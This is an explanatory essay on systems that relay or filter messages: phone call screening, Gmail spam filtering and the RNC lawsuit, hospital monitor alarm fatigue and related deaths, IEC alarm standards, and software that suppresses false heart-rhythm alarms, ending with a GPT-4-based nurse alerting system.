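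Apple pauses screening for 24 hours after an iPhone makes an emergency call. This covers the most obvious danger, a dispatcher calling back and getting an automated question, but it doesn't cover every call-back. If a neighbour calls an ambulance for an elderly man and gives the dispatcher the man's number, his iPhone will keep screening because it didn't make the emergency call. The same applies to a parent whose child's school has called 911. Saving important numbers in advance, as Apple suggests, works only if the owner can foresee the call and the caller uses the saved number. The phone does not screen calls while its owner is roaming.

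### How the law treats filtering

American law gives email providers wide freedom to filter. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act protects an online service from liability when it acts in good faith to restrict material it considers objectionable. A provider that misjudges a message in good faith keeps this protection. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a federal court held in 2023 that a company such as Google could treat spam, including marketing email, as objectionable.

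Unlike the American provision, which protects a relay that blocks messages, the European Union's "mere conduit" rule (Article 4 of the Digital Services Act) protects a company from liability for the content of information it only transmits. To qualify, the company must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information in it. An intermediary that rewrites messages, or picks which ones to pass on, would have trouble meeting these conditions. Failing to meet them would not make its filtering unlawful or, by itself, entitle the sender of a lost message to compensation.

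The 2023 ruling came in a lawsuit by the Republican National Committee (RNC), which accused Google of hiding its fundraising emails. The complaint cited research from North Carolina State University in which Gmail marked about 68% of Republican campaign emails as spam and 8% of Democratic ones, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. The gap is large, but it doesn't show that Google intended it. The two parties' campaigns may have used different mailing methods, which a filter that responds to complaints and sending habits would treat differently. The researchers objected to how the RNC read their work, according to *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026) by Eric Goldman, a law professor who is openly scornful of the lawsuit.

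The RNC also alleged that Google sent RNC emails to spam folders for a short period each month from February to September 2022, as the Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) records. It said the problem stopped after it sued. The RNC tried again after the first dismissal, and this time the trial court rejected Google's Section 230 defence but still dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in January 2026.

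The court's reasons would matter to any sender whose messages a relay has suppressed. The Republican National Committee (RNC) argued that Gmail should have the duties of a common carrier, a business such as a railway that must serve everyone. The judges thought the comparison a poor fit, and the RNC was not a Gmail customer; it only sent mail to people who were. They also declined to impose on Google a duty of care to senders, since this "would risk deterring beneficial spam filtering activity", as Goldman quotes them. A hospital whose warning went missing in Gmail would have a more sympathetic case, but it too would be writing to Google's customers without being one.

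In August 2026 Google announced a programme for candidates, parties and political action committees, which raise money for campaigns. The programme, which began on 8 September, would let them bypass the spam filter more easily, according to *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. An earlier version ran from September 2022 to January 2023, according to Google's *Gmail Verified Sender Program Pilot technical implementation*. Republicans welcomed the new programme as a chance to fix what they see as bias, while Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, predicted a flood of unwanted mail.

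Republicans have since found new support for their complaint. *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports two economists' estimate that filtering by Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo cost Republican candidates $117 million in donations during two periods of 2025. One period ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist that had been wrongly flagging fundraising emails. If the account is right, an error in one shared list can spread to every provider that relies on it. The total is less certain because it rests on about 142,000 missing first-time donations averaging more than $800 each, a lot for a first gift in response to an email.

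To join Google's programme, senders must prove their identity with SPF and DKIM, as all bulk senders to Gmail already must. They must also keep their average rate of spam complaints below 0.3% over 14 days, according to Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026). A campaign that emails a million people could therefore receive almost 3,000 complaints and stay within the limit. These conditions verify the sender's identity and limit complaints, but they do not test whether a message is urgent or true.

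## Hospital alarms passed on unfiltered, and alarm fatigue

Spam filters and call screening do harm when they hide an important message, but relaying every message can also do harm, as with hospital patient monitors. A monitor tracks signs such as heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one of them crosses a set limit. The alarm usually sounds both in the patient's room and at a central nurses' station, and some hospitals repeat it on hallway speakers or scrolling signs. Faster, higher-pitched beeps generally mean a more serious problem. The station and the signs pass on the monitor's alarms unchanged, so the nurses have to pick out the emergencies.

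### How many alarms sound, and how few need action

*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages of 123 to 157 alarms per bed per day in four intensive-care units. Of these, 11 to 16 were critical (red) alarms. At these rates, a nurse looking after two patients would get an alarm about every five minutes.

Other estimates vary widely. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives up to 152 alarms a day for each child outside intensive care. For intensive care, *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites 150 to 400 per patient per day, while *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites 950 to 987. Patients and alarm limits differ between hospitals, and researchers also count different things. In a Kenyan unit for newborns, *Evaluation of Pulse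 Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms, but only 44% were audible. The rest were silent, on-screen alarms.

Most alarms need no action, though the share depends on what counts as action. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) cites earlier observational studies in which about 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) reports that less than 23% of intensive-care alarms need action.

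*Amendment 2* (2020) to IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, defines an alarm as "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that staff must act to prevent harm within the time the alarm's priority implies. The action can be as small as checking the patient or correcting an alarm limit. Klopfenstein and colleagues count neither as an action, so their method would class some alarms as needing no action even though they are actionable under the standard.

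Hospital researchers also use "false" more narrowly than this discussion does. They usually call an alarm false only if no change in the patient's condition triggered it, for example when a cough disturbed the signal. They count an alarm for a brief, real dip in oxygen that corrects itself as valid, although it wastes just as much of a nurse's time.

Kowalczyk (2011) reports in The Boston Globe that Roger Mark of MIT reviewed records from 447 intensive-care patients and found that 43% of even the most urgent alarms, the crisis alarms that signal immediate danger, were false. Mark thought the manufacturers' incentives were partly to blame. A manufacturer may be sued if its monitor misses a real event, but if a nurse ignores an alarm and the patient dies, the nurse is blamed. The manufacturer also doesn't pay for the nurse's wasted time, so it has reason to make the monitor sound at a much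 lower probability of danger than the cost rule would set for the hospital as a whole.

### Deaths linked to alarms

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and 5 in extra care or a longer stay, according to ECRI, a nonprofit that researches health-care safety.

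The 80 deaths should not all be attributed to alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* lists the main contributing factors, and one event could have several. Staff had inappropriately turned off the signal in 36 events. The alarm system was absent or inadequate in 30, the signal was not audible in all areas in 25, and the settings were wrong in 21. A missing or inaudible alarm is a failure to deliver a message, and passing on fewer messages would not fix it. The switched-off alarms are closer to alarm fatigue, because people sometimes turn alarms off to escape the noise.

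The commission also warned that hospitals report voluntarily and that the reports cover only a small proportion of events. The reports therefore cannot show how common such deaths are or whether they are becoming more common.

Pennsylvania had more thorough reporting of medical errors. Kowalczyk reports that an ECRI analysis for the Globe found 35 deaths there related to monitor alarms since June 2004. It attributed 28 to some failure by staff, and nine of those, about a quarter of all the deaths, involved alarm fatigue. Cynthia Lacker, the ECRI analyst who oversaw the data, said that many of the patients were elderly and extremely ill, and that a faster response might not have saved them.

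The Globe and ECRI also reviewed 216 reports that manufacturers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths involving monitor alarms. In 49 of the cases, the hospital said the monitor gave no warning, but its internal record showed that it had worked. Often the volume was too low to hear, sometimes because nurses had turned it down to spare themselves and their patients the noise. In another 25 cases, staff had silenced the alarm, by accident or on purpose. The manufacturers had an interest in clearing their own machines. In nearly 100 cases, they could not determine exactly what had gone wrong.

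### The death at Massachusetts General Hospital, 2010

In January 2010 an 89-year-old man died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after his heart slowed and then stopped over 20 minutes. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps at the nurses' station or seeing the messages on three hallway signs, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *State reports detail 11 patient deaths linked to alarm fatigue in Massachusetts*.

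Those beeps were lower-level alarms for a low heart rate. The monitor's crisis alarm, meant to be the most urgent, was off. Kowalczyk (2010) reported in *Heart alarm was off; device issues spotlight a growing national problem* that someone had inadvertently left it off. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient's death brings focus to recurring problems with critical alarms*, the hospital's chief nurse, Jeanette Ives Erickson, suggested that someone might have turned it off during another patient crisis, thinking they had only paused it. A nurse on a routine check found the patient in crisis.

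Nurses on the unit told investigators that constant alarms through the working day had desensitised them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death, according to The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010). The hospital settled with the man's family for $850,000, according to The Boston Globe's *MA ’alarm fatigue’ suit settled* (2011).

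The case is weaker evidence against relaying everything than its fame suggests, because the most important alarm never sounded; a person had suppressed it. The lower-level alarms did sound, and nobody acted on them. The nurses gave their explanation after a death, when they had reason to blame the noise, but it is hard to blame one person's carelessness when ten people failed to respond over 20 minutes.

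The crisis alarm might not have saved him either. At another American hospital, Kowalczyk reports, a monitor sounded at least 19 alarms for dangerous heart rhythms over nearly two hours. Staff silenced them at the central station without treating the patient, who died.

Massachusetts General disabled the alarm off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors within a day of the death. It also temporarily assigned a nurse in each unit to listen for alarms. Later it began to make some monitors less sensitive to unimportant changes, and tightened its standards for deciding which patients needed a monitor at all. An industry working group considered making critical alarms everywhere impossible to turn off, but rejected the idea because caregivers objected that they sometimes need quiet to deal with the problem that set off the alarm.

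Hospital engineers told the Joint Commission that some staff had disconnected monitor speakers or taped over them. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses in southwest China. One had seen colleagues turn off blood-pressure monitoring, so the machine would not sound an alarm even if the pressure fell to 20. These staff had made their own filters, which were very bad because they did not separate urgent alarms from trivial ones. A taped speaker muffles the alarm for a cardiac arrest as much as one set off by a cough.

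### Do more alarms slow nurses down?

The cases suggest that too many alarms can make nurses miss an important one, but they cannot show how often this happens. By 2016, two studies had linked heavy alarm exposure with longer nurse response times. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues then studied response times in more detail by filming 100 children and 38 nurses for 551 hours on one unit at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They matched the video to time-stamped alarms from the monitoring network.

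Only 50 of 11,745 alarms, about one in 235, were actionable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*. But almost all the alarms were valid, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes for alarms in general, while the average for the 50 actionable alarms was under a minute.

A nurse who takes ten minutes to respond to an alarm may have judged correctly that it could wait. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* interprets the fast responses as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. They responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, so the monitor's label was still useful to them. They were slower when a child's family was in the room, perhaps because a parent could call for help.

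Two other findings are consistent with alarm fatigue, though both have other possible explanations. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of their shift, but people tire during a shift whether or not alarms are sounding. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Years of false alarms might have made the experienced nurses slower to respond, but Zhu and colleagues heard that some new nurses stop whatever they are doing for any alarm because they cannot yet tell which ones are serious. This takes time away from their other patients.

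Fifty important alarms are also too few to reveal a rare disaster. Even if the nurses had missed none of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The average delay could be under a minute even if one or two delays were long.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) collected far more data for *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, using 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments to measure how long staff took to confirm each one. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm high-severity alarms and 132 seconds to confirm low-severity ones.

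They then compared confirmation times with the number of alarms per hour. Every 128 extra alarms an hour added one second to the confirmation time for high-severity alarms, while only 4.8 extra alarms added a second for low-severity ones. The urban and academic departments averaged 120 alarms an hour. If the relationship holds across the whole range, that load would delay confirmation by about one second for high-severity alarms and about 25 seconds for low-severity ones.

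These results count against a simple version of the alarm-fatigue argument, that each extra alarm noticeably delays the response to the next emergency, but they do not rule out fatigue that develops over years. A nurse who has slowly become used to alarms will bring that habit to quiet and busy hours alike, so comparing those hours will not reveal it. Confirming an alarm is also different from treating the patient, as the 19 silenced alarms show.

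Researchers have not settled on a way to measure alarm fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition. Questionnaires were the most common measure, and only six studies used observation or direct measurement. Questionnaires can show that nurses are worn out and irritated, which matters in itself, but not that they miss emergencies.

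Strong evidence shows that nurses get far more alarms than they can use and respond slowly to most of them. Evidence that the excess makes them miss real emergencies comes mainly from investigations after deaths and from nurses' own accounts. That is enough to take the danger seriously, but not to estimate reliably how many more emergencies a hospital would catch by halving its alarms.

### Cutting alarms by changing the settings

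A hospital can reduce alarms without adding an algorithm that suppresses them. It can change the limits at which monitors sound, make monitors wait briefly before sounding, or replace worn electrodes. The relays can then continue to forward every alarm they receive.

Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore tried to reduce alarms caused by patients' movements and by slight changes that needed no extra care. It cut alarms on one unit from 300 to 100 per patient per day, according to the Massachusetts Nurses Association's *‘Alarm fatigue’ a factor in 2nd death*. A nurse with three patients would still have had 300 alarms a day.

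Changing alarm limits has had mixed results elsewhere. Ferreira and colleagues describe a project by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% cut alarms needing no action by up to 43%. Another project in the same review tailored the limits to individual patients and produced more alarms overall, which could still be an improvement if the extra alarms were useful. Ferreira and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found alarm-management programmes had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms.

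Delaying alarms briefly can remove many more of them. In the Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, so monitors that waited slightly longer than that before sounding would have dropped them. But every remaining alarm would have come half a minute late, which could be dangerous for a baby who had stopped breathing. After a hospital complained that General Electric's monitors reacted to the slightest change in a baby, the company changed the software so that hospitals could set a shorter delay of 5 to 15 seconds, according to Kowalczyk.

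Training nurses to manage alarms may also help. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports 694 alarms before a set of workshops, of which 79.5% were false, and 522 afterwards, of which 48.9% were false. False alarms fell by more than half, from about 552 to 255, but true alarms rose from about 141 to 262. The workshops should not have affected how sick patients were, so the patients or the way observers classified alarms may have differed between the two periods.

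Hardly any of this research measured what happened to patients. Ferreira and colleagues warn against treating fewer alarms as proof of safer care. On the Philadelphia unit, an actionable alarm occurred about once in 11 hours of filmed care, and deaths are far rarer. A hospital could make its monitors much quieter by widening the alarm limits and not learn for years whether the change had led to a death. But it would know what it had changed. If it raised the upper limit for heart rate from 120 to 130, doctors could say which patients would no longer set off the alarm.

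The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in effect from January 2026, still require American hospitals to improve the safety of their clinical alarm systems.

### What the international standard asks of a relay

The IEC standard covers the risk of too many alarms as well as the risk of losing one. It calls an alarm signal a "nuisance" if experts would agree that the harm associated with it outweighs the benefit of the action it leads to. This is the same comparison as in the cost rule, but made by a panel of experts. A device's maker must use a risk analysis to assign each alarm a priority. High priority means staff should interrupt what they are doing, medium means they should re-plan their current work, and low means they should consider the alarm when planning later work.

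The standard divides an alarm system into three functions, which one machine may perform. The source starts the alarm. The integrator distributes it, and can combine alarms or redirect one to someone else. The communicator produces the sound or display that notifies the operator, usually a nurse. The integrator and a remote communicator together act as a relay.

A network that carries alarms away from the bedside can be one of two kinds.

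| | Distributed alarm system | Distributed information system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To notify staff of an alarm | To give staff details of an alarm they already know about |
| Delivery | Each part confirms or guarantees delivery to the next | No guarantee |
| If the link fails | A technical alarm starts at all relevant communicators | A remote communicator that cannot meet this rule must carry a warning not to rely on it for alarms |

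The standard gives a one-way pager as its example of a device that needs the warning. The rules also say that if someone has turned off all of a monitor's sound because its alarms sound elsewhere, the monitor must turn the sound back on when its link to the distributed alarm system fails.

Edward Harrigan's death shows why a failed connection needs its own alarm. Harrigan, 87, was wearing a wireless heart monitor at Tobey Hospital in Massachusetts in September 2008. Its battery ran down, and the nurses' station displayed a flat line for more than two hours, Kowalczyk reports. Nurses checked on him but nobody changed the battery, so the monitor could not raise an alarm when his heart failed. At the time, the hospital's system did not sound an alarm for a low battery, though it later did.

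A technical alarm works only if staff treat it as urgent. In January 2009, at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston, the cables from a patient's chest to her monitor came loose. The monitor gave a low-pitched beep repeatedly, but nurses later said they had not heard it, and she stopped breathing before anyone came. State investigators cited alarm fatigue and said staff lacked a sense of urgency about low- and mid-level alarms. An intermediary that relayed this alarm without changing its priority would have passed on a priority that was too low from the start.

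Some distributed alarm systems also let the nurse reply, either accepting or rejecting responsibility for the alarm. If she rejects it, the system can pass the alarm to someone else. If she doesn't reply within a set time, the system enters a state called "responsibility undefined", meaning that nobody is responding. The standard distinguishes this state from a broken link. The *Mesaba*'s operator had no such signal to prompt him to call the *Titanic* again.

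The standard permits software to change how urgent an alarm sounds. Clause 6.2 specifies what makers must disclose about "intelligent" alarm systems, including those that change a signal's volume, pitch, tempo or urgency. Disclosure helps a hospital decide what to buy and how to train its staff, but it is less useful to a nurse on shift who hears a quiet beep and cannot tell whether software has softened it.

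The standard makes alarm logs optional, but if a system keeps one for the hospital's management, it must record every change to the alarm settings, and nobody may edit or delete the entries. Such a log could show investigators when someone switched off a crisis alarm like the one in Boston. It might not show what the alarm would have detected, because the standard lets a system stop processing the signals behind an alarm while that alarm is off.

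## Software that silences hospital alarms it judges false

Loose electrodes and restless patients still cause false alarms after a hospital has adjusted its alarm limits. Researchers have therefore written software that checks each alarm as a monitor raises it and silences those it judges false. This software is a filtering relay that uses suppression. Much of the research concerns alarms for dangerous heart rhythms, some of which can kill within minutes.

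### Checking the heartbeat against the pulse

Hospital monitors base heart-rhythm alarms on the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. If an electrode comes loose or the patient moves, the ECG can show what looks like a racing heart or no heartbeat. Other sensors can still detect the patient's normal pulse, including a line in an artery that measures blood pressure and a light sensor, often on a finger.

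In 2015, 38 teams entered a competition to write software that could tell false heart-rhythm alarms from real ones. PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, ran it with the Computing in Cardiology conference. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015), on the competition's website, gave entrants a sample program to start from. *False alarm reduction in critical care* (Clifford, Kella and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the results.

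The sample program first checks whether the blood-pressure signal is clean enough to trust. If it is, the program works out the heart rate from that signal and compares it with the alarm. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm for a heart rate below 40 beats a minute, but the blood pressure rises and falls 75 times a minute. The two rates don't match, so the program silences the alarm. If the patient has no blood-pressure line, the program uses the light sensor in the same way. If the program has no clean signal to compare, the alarm sounds.

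The program needs a stricter rule for stopped-heart alarms because a heart that has really stopped produces no pulse, and the program's quality check classes a signal without a pulse as poor. It silences these alarms only if it finds a clean, regular pulse.

*False alarm reduction in critical care* reports that the sample program silenced 38% of the false alarms in the competition's test and 14% of the real ones. The organisers had warned that it was "particularly unsuitable" for two of the rhythms, one of which was ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm that begins in the heart's lower chambers. When this rhythm is relatively slow, the pulse can still look fairly normal, so the second signal makes a real alarm look false. An earlier blood-pressure check by Aboukhalil and colleagues had the same weakness. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* reports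 that it silenced 59.7% of false alarms and no real ones except in ventricular tachycardia, where it silenced 9.4% of the real alarms.

Learned models detect patterns across all the signals at once, rather than only comparing two heart rates. These patterns include the shapes that movement and loose electrodes leave in an ECG. Developers train the models on recordings of alarms that experts have labelled real or false. The models also score how likely each alarm is to be real, so a hospital can choose how low the score must be before the software silences an alarm.

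*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) also built some physiology into the training. Besides classifying each alarm, its model had to output the settings for a simple simulation of blood flowing through elastic arteries, and it was penalized when the simulated pressure didn't match the patient's. Electrical noise doesn't move blood, so a model that treated noise as heartbeats would tend to produce the wrong pressure wave. The simulation is needed only in training.

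A second signal helps only if it is reliable, and a faulty one can do more harm than a missing one if the software relies on it. Only 36% of the recordings included blood pressure. In a test, removing blood pressure lowered the model's score by 1.33 points on the competition's 100-point scale, while replacing it with random noise lowered the score by 4.98 points.

### How the 2015 entrants did

The competition used 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. They covered five conditions: a stopped heart, an extremely slow heart, an extremely fast heart, ventricular tachycardia, and ventricular flutter or fibrillation, in which the lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. At least two experts reviewed each alarm. The organisers excluded alarms on which fewer than two-thirds of the reviewers agreed, which removed the most doubtful cases. They gave entrants 750 alarms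 to work with and kept the other 500 for the test.

Entrants could compete in real time, using only the signals from before the alarm, or retrospectively, using up to 30 seconds of signals after it as well. Filip Plesinger's team won the real-time event with a score of 81.39, silencing 88% of false alarms and 8% of real ones. Sibylle Fallet's team won the retrospective event with a score of 85.04, silencing 80% of false alarms and 1% of real ones.

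*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, a later review, attributes the fall from 8% to 1% to giving one algorithm more time, but the two figures come from different teams. Fallet's program silenced 6% of real alarms in real time, so the extra 30 seconds made a smaller difference than the review implies. The retrospective test also had only 250 alarms, of which perhaps 80 were real. Since 1% of 80 is about one alarm, the true rate could easily be several times higher.

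The organisers called the 1% figure debatable but thought it might be acceptable in a hospital that could wait 30 seconds. American standards at the time required a monitor to sound within ten seconds of the start of the event. Waiting another 30 seconds would matter a good deal to a patient whose heart had stopped, though little if the cause was a loose electrode.

When the organisers let the 13 best entries vote on each alarm, the combined vote scored higher than any single entry, with 84.26 in real time and 87.04 retrospectively. A vote of all 38 teams' final entries scored only about 60 in real time, because the weak programs could outvote the good ones.

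### What the score rewards

The competition's score, usually multiplied by 100, is:

score = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + 5 × FN)

The software's correct decisions are TP, the number of real alarms it lets sound, and TN, the number of false alarms it silences. Its errors are FP, the number of false alarms it lets sound, and FN, the number of real alarms it silences. Each silenced real alarm counts five times.

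The formula implies a threshold for silencing an alarm. Suppose a program's score over many alarms is s, expressed as a fraction, and the next alarm has a probability p of being real. The score changes in proportion to what that alarm adds to the numerator minus s times what it adds to the denominator.

- Sounding the alarm adds p to the top on average and 1 to the bottom, for a net effect of p − s.
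- Silencing it adds 1 − p to the top and (1 − p) + 5p, or 1 + 4p, to the bottom, for a net effect of (1 − p) − s(1 + 4p).

Sounding the alarm is better for the score when p − s is larger than (1 − p) − s(1 + 4p), which rearranges to:

p > 1 / (2 + 4s)

At a score of 0.85, the threshold is about 18.5%. Under the cost rule, this means treating a missed arrhythmia as 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

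A hospital would be unwise to adopt this threshold. If 100 alarms each had an 18% chance of being real, a program that maximised its score would silence all of them, including about 18 dangerous arrhythmias, to spare staff 82 needless checks. Someone who thought missing a real alarm was 500 times as bad as a needless check would silence an alarm only if its chance of being real was below 0.2%. Staff may be even stricter. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study in a heart-surgery intensive-care unit, one participant estimated that 85% of alarms were false but said, "You are obligated by ethics to check every one of them."

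The organisers needed to rank research programs, and a penalty of five is more defensible for that purpose. With a penalty of 500, one missed alarm in a test of 500 would roughly halve an otherwise perfect score, and luck would decide the winner. The score becomes a problem when researchers treat it as a measure of a program's safety.

In the 2015 competition, Plesinger's winning program silenced about three more real alarms in real time than Fallet's and about 38 more false ones. A hospital should prefer the winner only if it thinks silencing a real alarm is less than about 12 times as bad as letting a false one through. A program that silenced every alarm would be useless, but it would have scored 30.4 on the competition's test alarms, close to the 31.4 for passing every alarm on.

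Some developers do not weigh the error of silencing a real alarm against the error of sounding a false one. *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives an alert only if the model's confidence that the alarm is real reaches 0.5. If that confidence were an accurate probability, the system would silence an alarm with a 49% chance of being real.

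### Silencing alarms with a guarantee

Later researchers concentrated on ventricular tachycardia because it had proved the hardest rhythm to judge. *VTaC*, a public collection released in 2023, contains 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms from American intensive-care units, 71% of them false. On its standard test set of 482 alarms, silencing every alarm would score higher (33.5) under the competition's scoring formula than relaying every alarm (28.4).

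*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes software built with the collection. It suppresses an alarm that its model rates very unlikely to be real, retains one that the model rates likely, and defers the rest for review. Syed and Yasaei also guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the alarms it silences are real, a kind of guarantee they had not found in earlier work on VTaC.

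To get the guarantee, the researchers kept 1,661 labelled alarms out of training and used them to test 59 thresholds for silencing. For each threshold, they counted how many alarms it would silence and how many of those were real. From those counts, they calculated the highest statistically plausible share of silenced alarms that would be real. A threshold passed if that share was 5% or less, and they chose the passing threshold that silenced the most false alarms.

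With 59 thresholds to try, one might pass by luck. The researchers therefore allowed each threshold only one fifty-ninth of the total 5% risk of error. Under this rule, a threshold that silenced no real alarms would need to silence at least 138 false ones to pass.

They also tested a rule that silenced an alarm only if a second score indicated that the signals were reliable. It silenced no more false alarms than the simpler rule at any limit they could certify. It also required more data, because a hospital that considers more rules needs more labelled alarms to prove that any of them is safe. Combining the two scores gave 885 candidate rules, and the stricter correction raised the minimum from 138 labelled alarms to 191.

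On the test set, the simpler rule silenced an average of 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of real ones over three training runs. Of the 137 real alarms, it silenced two in the first run, three in the second and one in the third.

The 5% in the guarantee limits the share of silenced alarms that are real, while the 1.5% in the results is the share of real alarms that the software silenced, which is what a patient with a dangerous rhythm would want to know. In a larger set of experiments, relaxing the guarantee from 5% to 10% raised the share of real alarms silenced from about 2% to 16% under the more elaborate rule. The software still stayed within its limit because it also silenced so many false alarms.

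The guarantee also assumes that the alarms are independent and come from the same source as those the software will later assess. The VTaC alarms are not independent, since each recording contributes about two on average. If a patient's unusual heartbeat causes the model to misjudge one alarm, it may well cause the same error again, so two alarms from that patient provide less information than alarms from two patients. Treating them as independent makes the 95% confidence too high. Syed and Yasaei repeated the analysis by resampling whole recordings instead of single alarms, and every threshold that had passed still passed. They present this as a check, not a second guarantee. They could not test whether separate recordings came from the same person because the data do not identify patients. They also did not test the software on alarms from other hospitals.

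A stricter version of the test also gives reason for caution. The researchers chose a threshold on one half of the set-aside alarms and checked it on the other half. The threshold passed in two of the three runs on the standard test set, and in only six of 15 in the larger experiments.

The limit also applies to alarms overall, not to each kind of patient. About 6% of alarms came without a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal. Of those the software silenced, more than 5% were real in two of three runs, with a high of 9.2%. The software had less evidence about these patients, and the problem didn't show in the overall error rate because the rate for everyone else was low. A hospital could easily avoid this by never silencing an alarm that lacks a second signal.

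### The trade-off on 1,000 alarms

The physics-informed model of Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues has a higher competition score on VTaC, averaging 85.08, with a spread of 1.65 between training runs. The best earlier result was 80.08. Syed and Yasaei's underlying model scored 83.33 at the threshold chosen for this score, and the test is too small to show which of the two models is better. But their certified rule, which silences alarms more cautiously, would score only about 80.

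Suppose a group of hospitals gets 1,000 ventricular tachycardia alarms, 710 false and 290 real, as in VTaC. Suppose also, for the table, that any alarm the software defers still sounds.

| | Relay every alarm | Syed and Yasaei's certified rule | Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms silenced | 0 | 531 | About 616 |
| Real alarms silenced | 0 | 4 | About 12 |
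| Real share of alarms that sound | 29% | 61% | 75% |
| Improvement in staff response needed to break even | None | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Competition score | 29 | About 80 | 85 |

The model with the higher score silences about 85 more false alarms, but also eight more real ones. It is the better choice only if silencing a real alarm is less than about 11 times as bad as letting a false one sound, and few hospitals would accept that ratio for a potentially fatal heart rhythm.

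Whether the certified rule helps patients depends on how often staff act on real alarms in time. The rule relays 98.5% of real alarms, and the other four never sound. Patients are therefore worse off if staff respond to the same proportion of the real alarms they hear as before. They can benefit if the quieter ward makes staff more attentive, but that proportion has to rise by a factor of more than 1 / 0.985, or about 1.5%. Staff who now act in time on 90% of real alarms would have to reach about 91.4% of those they hear to break even.

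That low bar is the best argument for this kind of filter. If fatigue makes staff miss even one real alarm in ten, staff in a ward where most alarms are real could plausibly catch enough extra real alarms to outweigh the four that the software silences. But staff who already act in time on more than 98.5% of real alarms cannot improve enough to offset those four. The earlier evidence on alarm fatigue does not show which situation is more common.

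The filter may also reduce alarm fatigue less than the table suggests, because it works only on ventricular tachycardia alarms. In the four intensive-care units described earlier, critical alarms of every kind made up only about a tenth of the total. Nurses would therefore hear nearly as many alarms as before, though they might trust the ventricular tachycardia alarms more.

The calculation also uses the measured miss rate, which is much lower than the guaranteed limit of 5%. At that limit, the software could silence about 28 real alarms along with 531 false ones, and staff response would then have to improve by about 11%.

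Finally, the calculation gives every miss the same weight. Some runs of ventricular tachycardia stop by themselves, while others lead to cardiac arrest, and the four silenced alarms could be of either kind. Silencing an alarm also prevents a colleague from responding to it if the nurse doesn't. If the rhythm continues, the monitor may raise another alarm, but the software may wrongly silence that one for the same reason. Clifford and colleagues limited the number of alarms from each patient in the 2015 competition and warned against using earlier alarms to judge later ones, because an error could carry over.

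Deferral could also make the table understate the harm. Syed and Yasaei describe it as a category for alarms that need review, and say it is not itself an alert. If deferred alarms waited silently for review, real ones could be noticed too late.

### A language model that decides which nurse to alert

Heart-rhythm software checks whether an alarm is real. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, tested a system that also checks whether the nurse can act on it. They used video of 28 residents and four nurses, recorded over seven lunchtimes in a Japanese dementia care home. Software tracked people's movements for signs that someone might fall, such as standing up suddenly.

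Fixed rules then discarded alerts about slow movements and alerts about fully dependent residents, who already had a nurse beside them. The system calculated a delay for each remaining alert, longer if the nurses were busy and shorter if the resident was moving fast. Next, it sent a description of the situation to GPT-4, a language model now several generations old, which rated the alert's priority and picked a nurse. The system dropped alerts with low ratings. If the chosen nurse did not acknowledge an alert in time, the system sent it to another nurse.

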